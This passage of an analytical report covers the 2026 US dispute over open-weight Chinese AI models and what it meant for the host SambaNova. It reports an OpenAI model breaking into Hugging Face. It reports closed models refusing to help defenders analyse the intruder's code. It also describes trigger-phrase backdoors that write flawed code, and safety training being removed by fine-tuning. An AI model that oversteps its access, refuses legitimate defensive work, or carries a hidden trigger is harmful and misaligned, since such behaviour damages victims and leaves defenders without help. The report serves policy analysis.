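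Downloaded weights also lack the server-side guardrails of a developer's own service, as Liu (2026) notes about DeepSeek in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The weights do retain the model's safety training, but users can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one person can fine-tune a model to strip out its safeguards and then pass the altered version to many others. This warning comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and from Z.ai, which itself publishes an open model, GLM-5.2.

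Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. When SambaNova dropped R1-0528 from SambaCloud, this did not affect copies people had already downloaded. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or see who is misusing the old one, whereas a closed vendor can ban an abusive user, fix a flaw for everyone at once or withdraw the model.

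Tse and colleagues point out that even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safety behaviour by accident. A bank that follows Liang's advice and trains a model on its private records should test the model again, because LatticeFlow's unfiltered score for the original may no longer apply.

SambaNova has some control over misuse on SambaCloud, where it could screen prompts and close accounts, but none over people who run the same weights elsewhere. Ault's statement was about enterprise customers and did not address what other people might do with the models. Since SambaNova mostly hosts weights that are already public, a criminal could still get a model after its removal from SambaCloud, though running it might be slower and less convenient. The developer's decision to release the weights matters most for the public.

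### How much risk do open weights add?

Defenders of open models argue for measuring marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. In their view, withholding the weights protects nobody if a criminal could get the same help from a search engine or a closed chatbot.

The US government adopted this approach in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting these models or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

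OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. Even then it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level OpenAI classed as high risk. It might have slightly raised the biological capability available from open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The test is more relevant to public risk than LatticeFlow's because it covers attackers who can change the weights.

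But a model that differs little from existing ones can still be highly capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. R1-0528 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Each new open model may improve only slightly on the last, but the improvements accumulate. Ten releases that each improve on the previous one by 5% produce a total improvement of 63%.

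The comparison with closed models also depends on whether criminals can use the closed ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. An open-weight model with the same abilities would have no lasting safeguard against that use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open models 6 to 12 months behind closed ones and describes the additional risk from open weights as still unclear. The success rate of skilled attackers shows that safeguards on closed models are far from perfect, so open weights add less risk than they would if those safeguards always worked.

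*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) provides more direct evidence on hacking. The British AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, an open model released a month earlier, and 28.5 for the best American models, which the testers ran with their outer safeguards switched off. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

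Open weights also help defenders, which any full account of marginal risk must include. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall (2026), in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere. His argument is convincing for models that are already public, but weaker for a future model more capable than any yet available, because its developer can still decide not to release it.

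DeepSeek now makes that distinction. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes rules from December 2026 that sort unreleased models into three tiers, with separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek may release a model weaker than the best open-weight model once it passes a safety assessment. A model that matches or exceeds the best open one needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee. If it also matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must first document a sufficient margin of safety. DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its own service.

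This policy bases release decisions on marginal risk, so it has the same weakness: the added risk can accumulate from one release to the next. Whenever any developer releases a stronger open model, the threshold for extra scrutiny rises, even if that release was a mistake. The committee's members come mainly from DeepSeek's teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

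## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

The Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later. Demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1, and performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Shares in Nvidia and other chip makers fell, as they had after R1. Some officials in Washington again considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, an idea their colleagues had blocked a year earlier.

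### The options officials considered

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four plans from 2025, all on the word of unnamed sources:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not export to without a licence.
- The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
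- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using the models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who feared stifling innovation killed all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan.

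The Entity List plan had resurfaced before K3. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. After K3, the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries spent weeks debating tougher measures. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, they discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

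These measures would affect a host such as SambaNova in very different ways. The Entity List mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a public file sends the company nothing. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has been on the list since January 2025, and American services still host its GLM models. Treasury sanctions are harsher because they generally forbid Americans from having any dealings with the sanctioned company. A ban on doing business with Chinese developers might not apply to a host that only downloads their weights. The proposed liability order targeted hosting most directly.

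### What a security guarantee would demand of a host

SambaNova's exposure would depend on what would have counted as a breach, which Axios does not report. Because SambaNova controls its own machines, it could reasonably guarantee that prompts stay in its data centres and that hosted models have no connection to their developers. It already tells customers much the same.

A developer could train a model to act normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then to write code with a hidden flaw. SambaNova's engineers could test for such behaviour but could not rule it out, because nobody can try every prompt. The same is true of Llama, but the order as described covered only Chinese models.

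Liability would then put a price on this uncertainty. Suppose a company earns $2 million a year from hosting a Chinese model, and a breach would cost it $100 million. Hosting loses money on average once the yearly chance of a breach exceeds

$2 million ÷ $100 million = 2%.

A host that cannot tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk does not know whether the business is worth having, and an insurer would face the same problem. Microsoft or Amazon could absorb a loss of that size more easily than SambaNova, so the order would probably have favoured the largest hosts. It would also have ended SambaNova's practice of choosing which models to keep based on customer usage, because a host that pays for breaches has to vet each model itself.

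The rule might not have applied to customers with their own racks. A bank that runs a Chinese model on its own premises is arguably the host and would bear the risk, unless the government also counted systems that SambaNova manages on subscription. The order could therefore have led some customers to buy hardware instead of using SambaCloud, and others to switch to American models.

### Theft, back doors and Huang's defence

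Officials accused Chinese AI developers of theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials had found "watermarks" of American models inside Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training K3 on its answers. Moonshot denied the distillation, TechRadar reported. A White House official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

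The other complaint was about security, particularly the fear that Chinese models contain back doors. Sanctions might deter theft but would do little for security, because copies of the weights would still circulate. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so controls can work only at particular chokepoints. K3's weights were published on 27 July. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced free software for running and further training the model on the day of its release.

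Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, became the best-known defender of the Chinese models. "Open-source models that are excellent should be used," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*. He called the back door a misconception, because companies can adapt a downloaded model and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Sandboxing addresses the fear that a model will send data to Beijing, but not the fear of flawed code, since an engineer may copy the model's code out of the sandbox and install it elsewhere. Agents also need access to email or files to be useful, and the hijacked DeepSeek agents in CAISI's tests did damage through such tools.

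Huang was open about Nvidia's interest in the dispute, telling Axios that "free AI should be great for chips." He reasoned that cheaper models bring in more users, who all need computing power. The same reasoning applies to SambaNova, which also sells chips.

### The industry letter and the alliance

On 24 July Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to treat distillation as theft in itself. The signatories concede that a developer cannot control weights after releasing them. They argue, much as Liang does, that open weights let organisations control their data, avoid being locked into one provider and own the value they create.

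The letter does not mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) pointed out. A company could therefore sign it without defending any Chinese model. The article also noted that every model developer among the first signatories already published weights, so none gave anything up by signing.

OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend. OpenAI's support was not wholehearted. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

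Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that develops and shares open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* gives the break-in at Hugging Face as its main example. Hugging Face's defenders used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions after closed models refused to do so. Nvidia concludes that defenders need capable models that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves.

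The incident is good evidence that refusals can obstruct defenders during an attack. It is weaker evidence for releasing every powerful model, because a closed vendor could instead approve trusted defenders in advance and give them a version that refuses less. Anthropic already limits access to Claude Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, though Huang wants the company to offer it to everyone. Advance approval would have helped Hugging Face only if it had obtained it before the attack, whereas it could download GLM-5.2 without asking anyone, as could an attacker.

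### Anthropic's refusal to sign

Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter. Critics including White House adviser David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make AI safer or favour defenders over attackers.

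Amodei argued against a ban because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A rule on hosting would bind SambaNova and its customers, but a criminal could still run the same weights on rented or stolen machines. He instead proposed tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

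His denial does not quite contradict the New York Times, since a company can seek restrictions without seeking a ban. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield Anthropic from competition. The first two of his alternatives would also slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Compulsory testing could restrict open models as well, depending on what happens to a model that fails. A closed vendor can add filters and retest its model, but a developer of open weights cannot rely on filters because users may leave them out.

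### What the government did by December

The administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American open models more competitive, according to The Decoder. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis's intelligence index, below the 53.9 scored by Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model. In October the American start-up Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, with 501 billion parameters.

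Congress focused more narrowly on government purchasing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which had become law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in the House on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department. The section names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, and also covers models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning or distillation.

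That last provision would limit what a company gains by owning a model. A contractor that fine-tuned a DeepSeek model on its own records could keep the weights "in perpetuity", as Liang recommends, but could not sell the result to the Pentagon. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers would probably count as a derived model too, although Liang had said that such versions "aren't DeepSeek models".

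On 16 November the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on remote access to American chips. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. The week before the restrictions, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive whose former company was suspected of diverting chips to China. No federal ban on hosting Chinese open-weight models appears to have followed by early December 2026.

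### SambaNova's part in the dispute

SambaNova was not among the letter's first 25 signatories, but it had signed by 3 August. On that date, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, listed more than 270 companies and organisations, including SambaNova, Intel, AMD and the chip maker Groq. Cerebras was not listed.

When Nvidia announced the alliance in the summer of 2026, it named Intel but not SambaNova as an inaugural partner. The alliance later grew to more than 230 members, according to The Decoder, so SambaNova may have joined since. Intel's membership does not commit SambaNova to anything, although Intel has invested in SambaNova and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, is also SambaNova's executive chairman, according to Hess (2026), in *SambaNova targets US$10B valuation as demand rises for cheaper AI inference*.

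Apart from the signature, SambaNova seems to have said little. No post listed on its blog between June and mid-November has a title about the dispute. Liang's earlier remarks, at Web Summit Vancouver in May, were about cost. He said that many organisations adapt open or existing frontier models because training their own is expensive. He added that companies usually start with a frontier model, look for something smaller and cheaper as their bills rise, and eventually train models on their own data to stand out from competitors. These remarks come from Web Summit's *The new diplomacy of the AI chip wars*, which the organisers produced with AI from an AI transcript, so they show his general argument rather than his exact words.

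In a television interview the same month, available on Dailymotion, Liang said that "even the open source models are now trillion parameter models" and that SambaNova focused on running large models fast. He did not mention that Chinese companies had built many of the largest open-source models.

### What SambaNova stood to lose

SambaNova's choice of models shows its interest in the dispute more clearly than its statements do. The table lists the six models in SambaNova's *SambaCloud models overview and specifications* at the end of June and those the company promoted or announced over the following months. SambaNova may have since removed some of these models.

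| Model | Developer | Country | Listed or announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | June |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | China | June |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (preview) | DeepSeek | China | June |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | US | June |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | US | June |
| Gemma 4 31B (preview) | Google | US | June |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | France | July |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | China | August |
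| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | China | October |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | November |

Six of the ten are Chinese, including all three that SambaNova added after the letter. Kimi K3, the model that started the dispute, is not among them. SambaNova had offered Alibaba's Qwen models since December 2024, before R1 came out. By 2026 it was also featuring Chinese models prominently in its marketing, and it advertised the SN50 with "the fastest MiniMax speeds in the world". If the government had banned Chinese models in July, SambaCloud would have lost the models it was promoting most and kept Llama, gpt-oss, Gemma and Mistral.

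Chinese models also help SambaNova win customers from closed vendors. In July, SambaNova made SambaCloud accept requests in Anthropic's format, and it said later fixes improved compatibility with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Developers can therefore keep using Claude Code but switch to a cheaper model. The market for such services is small but growing. Fortune (2026) reported data from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of AI-buying businesses that paid for model-serving platforms rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July.

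Government sales give SambaNova an opposing incentive. It hired a senior executive in August partly to expand its business with governments, and in July it joined the consortium for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for AI in science. The purchasing bans in Congress would not stop an agency from buying a SambaNova rack and running gpt-oss on it, but they would make MiniMax's speed on that rack irrelevant to the agency.

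SambaNova's chips can run any model whose weights the operator has, and much of its business depends on selling the chips. It unveiled the SN50 in February, claiming five times the computing power of the previous chip and support for models of more than 10 trillion parameters. Blake (2026) reported in *SambaNova Systems Lands Emergys Deal for Agentic AI* that Oracle agreed in October to host the chip in its data centres. General Atlantic led the July financing at an $11 billion valuation, nine days before Moonshot unveiled K3. Quartz (2026) reported that SambaNova expected to raise more in a second stage. Neither SambaNova nor JPMorganChase named the models that the bank would run.

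SoftBank, the SN50's first customer, plans to use it in Japan for "both open-source and proprietary frontier models", according to SambaNova (2026). To run a proprietary model, SoftBank or SambaNova would need a contract with its developer to use the weights. SambaNova has named no such developer for the plan, and all six models on its June list were available for download. The plan still suggests that SambaNova does not depend only on open models. If closed models came to dominate the market, SambaNova could sell chips to the companies that run them, but it would need the developers' permission to offer the models on SambaCloud.
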